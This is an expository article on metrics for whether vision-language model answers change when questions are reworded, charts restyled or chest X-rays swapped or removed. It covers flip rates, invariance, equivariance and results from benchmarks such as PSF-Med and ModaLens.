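# Consistency and sensitivity metrics for multimodal models: measuring whether answers change when the input changes

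## What it means for an answer to change when the input changes

A vision-language model takes images and text and returns text. A user might give it a chest X-ray and ask whether a lung has collapsed, or give it a bar chart and ask which country exported the most. Consistency and sensitivity metrics measure how the model's answers change when an evaluator deliberately changes the input. The evaluator rewords the question, redraws the chart or substitutes another patient's X-ray, asks again, and counts how often the answer differs. Some of these changes should alter the answer and others should not, so a high count can be good in one test and bad in another.

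The model converts the picture into a sequence of tokens, numerical units like those that encode words. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google that takes in each X-ray at 896 by 896 pixels and represents it with 256 tokens. The model processes these together with the question's tokens and produces its reply one token at a time. The reply does not have to depend on the image, because the model can produce a fluent answer from the text alone.

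Visual question answering is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task and provided a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the answers are a few words long, so a program can mark them, and accuracy on a fixed test set became the usual score.

### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy counts correct answers without showing how the model arrived at them, and on the early datasets a model could answer many questions correctly without using the image. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined a simple neural network's answers to 263 questions, each asked about at least 25 different images. On 56% of these questions, the network gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Where it gave the same answer for just over half of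 the images, its accuracy averaged 56%, slightly above its 54% on the whole validation set. Repeated answers could often be correct because people had written the questions while looking at the images, so "What covers the ground?" came up only where there was snow on the ground.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports how often guessing succeeds on the 2015 dataset. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A model trained on the questions without the images scored 48.2%, about four fifths of the best score among three models that received both (54.4% to 60.4%). A text-only baseline like this, in which the same model or a language model answers without the image, shows how much of a score can come from the questions alone.

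To fix this, they showed workers a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and had them pick an image for which the answer would be different. A text-only model has to give the same answer for both images in such a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. The answers have to vary for each question, because if they were balanced only across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" nearly always goes with "yes". Models trained on the old data scored between six and seven points lower on the new data. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) then rearranged the questions so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test data, and existing models again did significantly worse. More recent models still have the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80%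 of their accuracy without the images.

Test sets with unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases need a further correction, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on cases where the correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on cases where it is "no". A model that answers "yes" with probability *p*, whatever the input, scores *p* on the first group and 1 − *p* on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50% for every *p*. Plain accuracy has no such fixed baseline. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) includes a block of 452 X-ray questions in which the finding is always present, so a constant "yes" scores 100%. It also reports that every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B was "yes", which gave the model an accuracy of 59.7% on questions about the presence of a finding and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%.

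Both corrections still give only an average over the whole test set. A model that beats its text-only baseline by ten points may have used the image for nearly every question or for only a few, and the average can't show which. Testing whether a particular answer depended on the image requires changing the image and asking the question again.

### Terms for changes and responses

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the image, the question or the accompanying text while everything else stays the same. An *answer-preserving* perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of replacing "Is there a pneumothorax?" with "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", where both terms name the same condition. For charts, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) redraws the same data with a different plotting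 library, palette or font. An *answer-changing* perturbation makes a different answer correct. *Chartographer* (2026) describes edits that change the data an answer depends on but keep the chart type, layout and question the same.

A *flip* is a change in the model's final answer between two versions of an input. A model that answers "no" when asked about "pneumothorax" and "yes" when asked about "collapsed lung" has flipped, whichever answer is right. The flip rate is the share of comparisons that flip, which can differ greatly from the share of questions with at least one flip. Suppose an evaluator rewords each of 100 questions in four ways, and one rewording per question changes the answer. Then 25% of the comparisons flip, but 100% of the questions have a flip.

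A question shown with its own image is *matched* input, and the same question with an image from another case is *mismatched* input. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ask every chest X-ray question both ways, changing only the image tokens. The correct answer may stay the same after the swap, since both patients may have clear lungs. The substitute image had a different label for the finding in question in only 9,347 of their 44,786 comparisons. A model whose answers always followed the labels would therefore flip its answer in about 21% of comparisons, and a flip rate far above that would be a fault.

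*Invariance* means giving the same answer after an answer-preserving change, for example naming the same tallest bar when the bars turn from blue to green. *Sensitivity* means changing the answer when the input changes, for example from "no" to "yes" when an X-ray with an enlarged heart replaces a normal one. (Doctors also use "sensitivity" for the share of true positives that a test finds. "True positive rate" is the other name for that quantity and avoids the clash.)

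*Equivariance* is a stricter demand: the answer must change in exactly the way that the edit requires. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, write this as a rule that links two correct answers,

*a*(*g*(*D*)) = φ(*a*(*D*)),

where *D* is the data behind the chart, *g* is the edit, *a* gives the correct answer and φ is the change that the edit calls for. If the edit doubles a series, φ is "multiply by two". If it deletes the tallest bar, φ sends the answer to "which is largest?" to the runner-up. Invariance is the special case in which φ leaves the answer as it was. A model that reads a bar as 40 and then, after the doubling, as 70 is sensitive but not equivariant. A model that reads 44 and then 88 obeys the rule perfectly even if the true values are 40 and 80.

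| Type of change | Answer stays | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving (reworded question, restyled chart) | Invariance. A model that reads the image well would do this, and so would one that never uses it. | Instability. At least one of the two answers is wrong. |
| Answer-changing (X-ray with the opposite finding, edited chart data) | Missed change. At least one of the two answers is wrong, perhaps because the image had no influence. | Sensitivity. The input influenced the answer, though the new answer may still be the wrong one. |

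If a model's answer changes when the correct answer stays the same, or stays the same when the correct answer changes, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Evaluators can detect these errors without an answer key. Even when the model's answer changes or stays the same as it should, the model may have been wrong both times.

### Three imaginary models

For example, an evaluator might have a set of yes-or-no questions about X-rays, where the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". The evaluator first rewords each question, then restores the original wording and replaces each X-ray with one that shows the opposite finding. One model always answers "yes", another answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability each time, and a third reads every image correctly.

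| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate, reworded question | Flip rate, opposite X-ray | Right on both X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the image | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who tested only rewordings would rate the constant model as highly as the perfect reader. One who tested only new images would rank the coin above the constant model, although neither one's answers depend on the X-ray.

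A reader that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, flips its answer on 18% of the rewordings (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the model that always says "yes" now looks more consistent than the reader. The reader also flips on 82% of the opposite X-rays, which is 64 points more than on the rewordings, while the gap is zero for the constant model and the coin. Real errors are rarely independent, because a hard X-ray tends to stay hard when the question is reworded, so the reader's flip rate on rewordings would be lower than 18%.

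### How the distinction entered multimodal testing

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, tested both kinds of change by using a generative network to remove objects from photographs. When the object was irrelevant to the question, the answer should have stayed the same, but three models of the time changed it in 6.5% to 17.9% of cases. The most consistent model was not the most accurate. For counting questions, they removed one of the objects to be counted, so the answer should have dropped by one, but the models failed to lower their answer by one in 78% to 81% of cases. The paper calls both kinds of failure "flipped", so a model that repeated its old answer to a counting question counts as having flipped, which is the reverse of the usual sense.

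The vocabulary came from work on text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed from metamorphic testing, a software technique that checks how a program's outputs relate to one another instead of checking each against a known correct output. Its invariance and directional expectation tests need no labelled data. Invariance tests make a change that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another in a customer's tweet, and check that the prediction stays the same. Directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

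Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, carried these terms over to visual question answering. Four of their tests are invariance tests. They reword the question, replace a word with a more general or more specific one ("jacket", "clothes"), reorder the options, or obscure parts of the image that do not bear on the question. The other two are directional expectation tests, which negate the question or replace an adjective with its opposite. Each test consists of pairs, and each model receives three separate scores:

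- Accuracy is the share of all individual answers that are correct.
- Self-consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers stand in the expected relation, the same on invariance tests and different on directional ones, whether or not they are correct.
- Comprehensive accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

For yes-or-no questions the three scores are not independent. A pair that shows the expected relation contains two right answers or two wrong ones, and a pair that breaks it contains exactly one right answer. It follows that

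accuracy = comprehensive accuracy + (1 − self-consistency) / 2.

The negation test shows why all three scores are worth reporting. LXMERT, the best-performing model in the suite, had an accuracy of 52% on it, about what random guessing would give. Its self-consistency was 28% and its comprehensive accuracy 17%, and the formula reproduces the 52% to within a point. Random guessing would have given 50% and 25% on those two scores. LXMERT's answers were more regular than guesses, because in roughly 72% of pairs it gave the same answer to a question like "Are there any apples in this picture?" and to its negation, so one of the two answers was correct. People who took the same test had a self-consistency of 89%.

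When questions were reworded, LXMERT repeated its answer in 84% of pairs but was right both times in only 62%. It gave the same wrong answer twice in the other 22% of pairs, which would count as successes under a flip rate.

Later work has measured the two behaviours separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, tests how steady a model's match between image and caption stays when the caption is paraphrased, and whether the match weakens when the caption contradicts the image. Other work has extended the requirement of being right on every version well beyond pairs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) group easy tasks into families of four close variants and collect six answers to each variant. From these they calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random for each variant, sixteen in all, are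 all correct. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

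## Flip rates when the question is reworded or the image restyled

To test invariance, an evaluator needs several versions of an input that all have the same correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan built and ran PSF-Med, their benchmark of chest X-ray questions, in five steps:

1. They had GPT-4 write three to five paraphrases of each question. Some replace a word with a synonym. Others reorder the sentence, make it more or less formal, or add a word like "any".
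2. They checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. A language model trained on clinical text turned both questions into vectors, and a pair stayed in only if the vectors' cosine similarity was above 0.90 (identical sentences score 1). They also dropped pairs like "Is there an effusion?" and "Can an effusion be ruled out?", where a "yes" to one agrees with a "no" to the other.
3. They gave the model the same X-ray with every version of the question. The model always produced its most probable token, so that repeating a question would give the same reply.
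4. A program searched each reply for words such as "present" or "not seen" and recorded a "yes" or a "no". It discarded replies like "possibly".
5. They compared the answer to each paraphrase with the answer to the original question.

To test restyled images, an evaluator does the same but edits the picture and leaves the question alone.

### Counting pairs or counting questions

Suppose there are *N* questions, and that question *q* has *m*(*q*) variants, of which *k*(*q*) get a different answer from the original. There are two common ways to turn these counts into a flip rate:

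pairwise flip rate = (sum of all *k*(*q*)) / (sum of all *m*(*q*))

any-variant flip rate = (number of questions with *k*(*q*) ≥ 1) / *N*

The pairwise rate is the chance that a randomly chosen rewording changes the answer. It matters to a doctor who asks a question once, in her own words. A hospital would want the any-variant rate when deciding which questions its staff can safely phrase however they like.

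PSF-Med's main results are any-variant rates. Both formulas compare every variant with the original question, whose wording is partly arbitrary. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also counted disagreements among all pairs of paraphrases on a subset of 500 questions. This count ranked the models in the same order.

If every question has *m* variants and each one flips independently with probability *p*, then

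any-variant flip rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

The appendix to PSF-Med has the data to test this for MedGemma-4B, a smaller model in the same family as MedGemma-27B, on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The pairwise flip rate was 4.8% regardless of how many paraphrases a question had. If flips were independent, the chance of no flips across three paraphrases would be 0.952³, or 86.3%, so 13.7% of questions should have at least one flip.

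| Paraphrases per question | Number of questions | Expected if flips were independent | Measured | Expected if only a third of questions could flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,247 | 13.7% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 2,018 | 17.9% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 1,733 | 21.8% | 18.2% | 18.0% |

Clustering would explain why the measured rates are lower. The any-variant rate counts a question once no matter how many times it flips, so it is lower when the same number of flips falls on fewer questions. With five paraphrases, a pairwise rate of 4.8% means an average of 0.24 flips per question. Only 18.2% of the questions flipped, so each of those flipped on about 1.3 paraphrases, compared with 1.1 if flips were independent. Flips would cluster this way if some X-rays are borderline and almost any change of wording can change the answer. The last column of the table assumes that two thirds of the questions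 never flip and that each paraphrase of the others flips with probability 14.4%. The results are close to the measured figures, though other patterns would also fit.

Any-variant rates are therefore not comparable when they use different numbers of variants. For the same model, the rate with three paraphrases was about a third lower than with five, though the three rows also use different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The formula can't convert one rate into the other because the amount of clustering is unknown. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the pairwise rate or using the same number of variants for every question.

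The gap between the two rates grows with more variants. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 versions of each image by shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels, padding or cropping the edges, shrinking it slightly, rotating it by 30 degrees, or printing a short text on it, such as "Answer 'No'". Five open models changed their answers on 4% to 9% of the edited images, but 23% to 52% of the originals had at least one edit that changed the answer. If the edits had changed answers independently of each other, that range would have been about 67% to 92%. Many of the edits are nearly the same (a shift of 8 pixels and one of 12, for example), so it makes sense that they tend to have the same effect on the answer.

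An any-variant rate also depends heavily on the kind of variant that changes answers most often. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on 93% of the images, but the printed texts alone affected 92%, while sideways shifts affected 19%.

Readers can easily mistake the share of rewordings that flip an answer for the share of questions with at least one flip. Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2026), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, gave two models five rewordings of each multiple-choice science question and found a consistency of 87.5% for LLaVA and 91.8% for MM-CoT. They average consistency over all rewordings, so the pairwise flip rates are 12.5% and 8.2%. Their diagram, however, marks a question as inconsistent when any of its answers differs. By that rule, from 12.5% to 62.5% of LLaVA's questions could be inconsistent, depending on how the flips are spread across questions.

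### PSF-Med's results

The first version of PSF-Med has 19,748 questions and about 92,000 paraphrases, on X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and Valencia, Spain (PadChest). Six medical models changed their answers to between 8% and 58% of the questions when they were reworded. MedGemma-27B was the most consistent, with flip rates of 8.1% on the Boston X-rays and 9.9% on the Valencia X-rays, while RadFM flipped on more than half of the questions in both sets. MedGemma-4B's flip rate was 15.6% on the Boston X-rays but 42.4% on the Valencia X-rays, so a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another.

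For the second version, Sadanandan and Behzadan added Vietnamese X-rays (VinDr-CXR) and had a language model judge whether each paraphrase was equivalent to its original. This version has 26,850 questions, about four fifths of them about whether a finding is present, and 92,856 paraphrases. Nine models had flip rates between 3% and 37%. The paper defines a flip per question but doesn't restate the unit when it gives this range. The lower maximum doesn't show that models improved, because the filter and the set of models had both changed, and the number of paraphrases per question had fallen from 4.7 to 3.5. Having fewer paraphrases by itself lowers a rate that counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer.

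In the first version, flip rates varied widely with the kind of rewording. They were 6–8% for synonyms, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", 10–15% for restructured sentences, and 25–35% for what the paper calls "negation-adjacent" paraphrases. These turn "Is there X?" into "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?". The differences between kinds of rewording were larger than those between most of the models.

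Some of the flips seem to come from the tone of the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on MedGemma-4B. One feature was strongly active for formal questions ("Is cardiomegaly present?") and almost inactive for casual ones ("Big heart?"). When this feature was active, the model was more likely to answer "no". Switching it off reduced the flip rate on the Boston X-rays from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewriting every question into one fixed template, which requires no access to the model's internals, reduced the flip rate to 12.4%.

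### Newer models on the leaderboard

saillab, the account of the University of New Haven laboratory behind PSF-Med, keeps a public leaderboard, which it last updated in August 2026. It uses only yes-or-no questions (12,791 of them, with 49,932 paraphrase pairs) and reports pairwise rates. Its figures therefore differ from the paper's even for the same model and hospital. MedGemma-4B's pairwise rate on the Boston X-rays is 8.3% here and 4.8% in the paper's appendix.

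On the full set, six medical models have average flip rates from 9.5% (MedGemma-27B) to 33.7% (RadFM). Each model's average leaves out any dataset on which it answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. This excludes two results, both with a flip rate of 0.8%: MedGemma-1.5-4B on the Vietnamese X-rays and LLaVA-Rad on the Spanish ones. If they were included, MedGemma-1.5-4B would average 8.7% and LLaVA-Rad 9.3%, and both would rank above MedGemma-27B.

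A separate table covers general-purpose models on the 500 hardest questions from each dataset. Its rates are not typical of the whole benchmark, and saillab warns against comparing them with the full-set table. Other benchmarks also select for difficulty; Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed on it. saillab (2026) also published the data behind its table, including how often each model answered "yes". The correct answer to every Vietnamese question in this set is "yes", so the last column below is also each model's accuracy on those questions.

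| Model | Pairwise flip rate, all three datasets | Pairwise flip rate, Vietnamese X-rays | "Yes" answers, Vietnamese X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.7% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 8.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 9.5% | 13.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.1% | 16.2% | 30.1% |

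On the Vietnamese X-rays, the models that flipped least were also the least accurate. GPT-5-mini had the lowest flip rate because it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Every flip requires one "yes", so a model that says "yes" to 4.2% of the questions and about the same share of paraphrases can flip on at most about 8.4% of the pairs. The 98% rule wouldn't have flagged this even if saillab had applied it here, because it applies only to constant "yes" answers and GPT-5-mini said "no" 96% of the time.

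The comparison is fairer on the Spanish X-rays, where 40% of the correct answers are "yes". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost equally accurate there (87.6% and 87.4%), but Sol flipped on 3.8% of the pairs and Haiku on 11.8%.

Claude Opus 5's flip rate was slightly higher with thinking on. Kimi K3 ranked first, but that ranking is less certain because the model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and about a tenth of its replies on the Boston X-rays were unreadable. Some flips in the table may also be random variation that would occur even if an evaluator repeated the same question unchanged.

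### Scoring free-form answers

Two yes-or-no answers either match or don't, but "a bench" and "a wooden park bench" match in meaning without being identical. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024), in *MM-R3*, designed a benchmark for such answers, with three tasks:

- Question rephrasing: GPT-3.5 wrote three new versions of each question, 3,516 in total.
- Image restyling: a program redrew 1,332 photographs of places in four styles, one of them greyscale and another resembling a mosaic, and the model described the place in two sentences.
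- Context reasoning: lines, shapes or patches of colour hid an object in 1,500 photographs, three ways for each, and the model had to name the hidden object.

To compare two answers, they turned each into a vector with a language model and counted the pair as consistent if the cosine similarity was above 0.7. The consistency score is the share of consistent pairs, and a second score is the average similarity across all pairs. In their worked example, a model answers "columbia", "north face" and "no" to three versions of a question whose correct answer is "north face". The three pairwise similarities are 0.27, 0.14 and 0.24, so the consistency score is 0 and the average similarity is about 0.22. The accuracy is 33%.

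This score compares every pair of answers and treats none as the original. If a model answers "copper", "copper" and "yes", only one of the three pairs agrees, so its consistency is 33%. If the first "copper" were the answer to the original question, one of the two variants would have changed the answer, so the pairwise flip rate would be 50%.

Any similarity threshold will misjudge some pairs of answers. "Person" and "baseball player" can both be right about the same hidden figure, but their similarity is 0.54, so they would count as inconsistent. Models also often began with "the masked region is", which made different answers look alike, so Chou and colleagues removed such phrases before scoring.

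Across nine models from 2023 and 2024, consistency on reworded questions ranged from 37% for mPLUG-Owl2 to 61% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was 85% consistent when asked the identical question several times, so most of its inconsistency came from the rewording. Consistency varied more on restyled images, from 23% for Qwen-VL-Chat to 80% for GPT-4o. On hidden objects, BLIP-2 was the most consistent at 82% but named the object correctly only 28% of the time. Gemini named it correctly 55% of the time, with a consistency of 45%.

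The scores also depend on the questions. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues) applied the same measures to newer models. LLaVA-NeXT had a consistency of 49% on MM-R3's reworded questions and 86% on reworded questions from OK-VQA, even though OK-VQA is one of MM-R3's two sources of questions.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

The main threat to any invariance test is that a paraphrase may ask something slightly different, so a correct new answer gets counted as a failure. Some of PSF-Med's paraphrases change the scope of the question with words like "significant". A model that sees a very small effusion could reasonably say "yes" to "Is there an effusion?" and "no" to "Is there a significant effusion?". "Is there any sign of X?" may likewise invite a "yes" on weaker evidence than "Is there X?", and this kind of rewording has the most flips.

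Medical synonyms can be just as misleading. Among PSF-Med's example flips, one pair replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung" and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". The replacements sound alike, but in a pneumothorax air collects around the lung, while in atelectasis part of the lung itself loses its air. A model that interprets "collapsed lung" as atelectasis is answering the wrong question, but its two answers about the X-ray don't necessarily contradict each other.

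The first filter, vector similarity, catches only large shifts in meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the threshold of 0.90 after inspecting 100 pairs, and two annotators agreed 94% of the time that pairs above it were equivalent. But average similarity was nearly the same for pairs whose answers flipped (0.966) and pairs whose answers didn't (0.969). A stricter threshold would remove more of the negation-adjacent paraphrases, but it's unclear whether those are bad test items or the most revealing ones.

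The leaderboard adds a stronger check, in which GPT-5-mini judged every pair and clinicians audited 1,200. Claude Haiku agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs, so the two disagreed on roughly 6% to 8%, about the same as the best models' flip rates. A flip rate of 6% could therefore include a good deal of benchmark error, although not every disputed pair is faulty and a faulty pair doesn't always change the answer. GPT-5-mini is also one of the models in the table, and the filter may favour it by keeping the pairs it labelled equivalent.

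But faulty paraphrases probably don't explain most flips. If they did, different models should flip on the same questions, and Sadanandan and Behzadan found an average correlation of only 0.07 between two models' flips, though one pair reached 0.43. Comparisons between models are safer than the rates themselves, because every model is tested on the same faulty pairs.

For MM-R3, Chou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and asked it to write new questions with that answer. People judged 93% of 300 sampled rewordings and 86% of 300 restyled images to be equivalent to the originals. One rewording that obviously fails begins "Can you identify the material", to which "yes" is a fair reply. In their later work, a reworded question about a make-up desk asks for "three alternative ways to refer to" it, which looks like a leftover from the instruction to GPT. Restyling can also change the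 correct description. One model described the mosaic version of a warehouse as a colourful stained glass window, which may well be what it looked like.

Editing an image can also change the correct answer. Rotating a photograph, for example, can change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?". Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model sort the questions by whether rotation should matter. Answers changed more often on questions where rotation should matter, but they also changed on a considerable number of the others. Redrawing a chart from the same data is safer, because the evaluator knows the numbers haven't changed.

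Chou and colleagues also tested people on 100 of the photographs with hidden objects, showing each in three versions. People's answers agreed in 95% of pairs, although only 66% matched the official label. The masks therefore rarely changed what people thought was behind them, so the models' lower scores, 82% at best, are mostly due to the models rather than the masks.

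## Flip rates when the image is swapped or removed

Rewording a question can't show whether the image affects the answer. To test that, an evaluator keeps every word the same and changes the picture. The mismatched-image test has five steps:

1. Take a question with its own image and any other text the model will receive, such as a radiologist's report.
2. Choose a substitute image from another case.
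3. Run the model once with each image, keeping the text identical.
4. Compare the two final answers, and count a flip if they differ.
5. For yes-or-no questions, also compare how strongly the model favoured "yes" each time.

The usual measure for the last step is the margin,

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no". A flip is a change of sign. If a swap lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing, although the odds of "yes" have fallen about twentyfold.

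### What a perfect reader would score

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" for a share *q* of the images, and the evaluator picks substitutes at random. A perfect reader flips only when one image is a "yes" case and the other a "no" case. The chance of "yes" then "no" is *q*(1 − *q*), and the chance of "no" then "yes" is the same, so

perfect reader's flip rate = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

If the evaluator removes the image instead, the reader has to guess from the text. Its answer changes only when that guess is wrong, so its flip rate is one minus the accuracy of its guesses. The last column below assumes that the reader always guesses the more common answer.

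| Share of "yes" cases | Perfect reader, random swap | Perfect reader, image removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% |

A perfect reader would therefore have a flip rate of 18% on a finding that one in ten patients has. If half of patients have the finding, 18% is far too low. A raw flip rate means little without the perfect reader's rate for comparison.

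The swap formula applies to each question separately. In ModaLens, the chest X-ray study by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 20% of all labels are "yes", so the formula would give a label change rate of about 32% if every finding were equally common. The label changed in only 20.9% of swaps. Some findings are much rarer than others, which lowers the average, and most substitute images came from the same patient, who often still had the same condition. Where labels exist, counting how often swaps changed the correct answer is safer than using the formula.

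A flip rate that matches the reference value doesn't prove that a model uses the image. A model that ignores the image and randomly answers "yes" with probability *q* also flips at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*).

### ModaLens

A radiology report often contains the answer to a question about the X-ray, so a model that receives both may not need the image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured how much the report matters by making the same swaps with and without it. They tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 frontal X-rays from 293 Boston patients, with 14 questions about each, for a total of 44,786 trials. Thirteen questions named a specific finding, and one asked whether the X-ray showed any acute problem in the heart or lungs.

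For each X-ray, they drew one substitute at random from the same patient's other studies, preferring studies with a different set of findings. The original and substitute studies were typically about five months apart. Nineteen X-rays came from patients with no other study, so their substitutes came from other patients.

The model's answer changed on 4.26% of trials with the report and 20.94% without it, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 17.7). With an earlier prompt that didn't ask for a yes or no, the rates were 4.70% and 17.07%. Some of the more detailed results come from that earlier prompt.

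The figure of 20.94% is almost exactly what a perfect reader would have scored, but the flips were mostly on trials where the correct answer had not changed. Under the earlier prompt and without the report, the model flipped on 14.9% of the trials where the correct answer changed and 17.7% of those where it stayed the same. Only 1,388 of its 7,644 flips (18%) came where the correct answer had changed, compared with the 21% expected if it had flipped at random. With the report, the flip rates were 4.3% where the correct answer changed and 4.8% where it stayed the same.

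The flips may still have been related to what the X-rays showed. The labels came from a program that reads the written reports, and a report may leave out something visible, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also ran a separate image classifier on the X-rays. Without the report, MedGemma-27B flipped on 37% of the trials where the classifier predicted a change in the finding and 12% of those where it predicted none. The classifier is a weak substitute for a radiologist, but a threefold difference is hard to explain if the model was answering at random.

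Five of the questions also distort the total. Under the earlier prompt without the report, the model answered "yes" to them at least 97.8% of the time, so its answers could hardly ever flip. They never flipped on atelectasis or support devices (tubes, wires and pacemakers). Both are common in these patients, so they add many changed labels but no flips, which probably explains part of the low flip rate on label-changed trials.

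Atelectasis and support devices also go against the main result. When the prompt asked for a yes or no, the model flipped more often with the report than without it on both findings (6.8% against 4.6% for atelectasis, and 11.0% against 1.4% for support devices). The 16.7 points are an average over findings with very different results. For pneumonia, the rate rose from 2.5% with the report to 33.2% without it.

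The image still had some influence on the margin when the report was present. Swapping the X-ray moved the margin by an average of 0.69 with the report, enough to double or halve the odds of "yes", and by 2.31 without it, a tenfold change in the odds. With the report, the margin moved by more than 0.5 on 32% of trials, but the answer flipped on fewer than 5%. Most flips came where the model had been close to undecided. The quarter of trials with the smallest starting margins flipped 15.1% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the quarter with the largest. Where the label changed, the margin moved towards the new label on 58% of trials with the report and 65% without it, where chance would give 50%.

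Averaging over all swaps can also hide opposite effects. *Perceptual Score* (2021), an early measure of this kind, defines a model's reliance on an input as the accuracy it loses when the evaluator removes that input's influence. *SHAPE* (2022) objects that random shuffling mixes substitutes from the same class with those from other classes, and that their effects on accuracy cancel out. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this by choosing substitutes according to their labels.

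### Which part of the report matters

Removing a report also shortens the prompt, which alone might change how the model treats the image. To check this, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues replaced the report with other texts. In this test they asked one question per X-ray, usually about a finding that the report mentions, so these rates are lower than those for all 14 questions.

| Text shown with the X-ray | Flip rate |
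|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4% |
| Report with the relevant sentences changed to the opposite | 2.5% |
| One sentence giving the answer | 3.1% |
| Only the report's closing summary | 4.3% |
| Standard clinical phrases, same length as the report | 7.1% |
| Neutral prose, same length as the report | 8.2% |
| No report | 10.3% |
| Report without the relevant sentences | 11.6% |

The full report lowers the flip rate by 9 points compared with no report, and neutral prose accounts for about 2 of those points. Most of the rest seems to come from sentences that give away the answer, because deleting only those sentences raised the flip rate to about its level with no report. The model also followed those sentences when they were false. After they were changed to say the opposite, its answers matched the original label only 4% of the time.

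Other models showed the same effect. MedGemma-4B flipped on 7.4% of trials with the report and 22.5% without it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested three models from other families on six common findings:

| Model | Flip rate with report | Flip rate without report | Balanced accuracy without report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 19.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.4% | 23.9% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 4.3% | 25.2% | 53.8% |

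LLaVA-NeXT had the highest flip rate without the report, yet its balanced accuracy on the original X-rays was barely above the 50% that a constant answer would score. Its answers depended on which X-ray it received but had little to do with the findings in the image.

### Following the report may be rational

A low flip rate when the model has the report isn't necessarily a mistake because, as Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out, a report is an expert's reading and deferring to an accurate one may be rational. Suppose that reports are right 95% of the time, the model reads X-rays correctly 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The odds of being right are then 19 to 1 for the report and 7 to 3 for the model's own reading. When the two conflict, the odds still favor the report by about 8 to 1, so the model should never flip. If the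 report says "yes", the model's margin should fall from 3.8 when the X-ray agrees to 2.1 when it doesn't. A sensible reader might therefore show the most common pattern in ModaLens, in which the margin moves but the answer stays the same.

This defence depends on the report describing the X-ray the model is given. In the swapped runs it didn't, and the standard prompt included no warning of the mismatch. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues added a warning that the report might not describe the image and might be wrong, the flip rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A hospital whose software might attach an old report to a new X-ray couldn't rely on such a warning.

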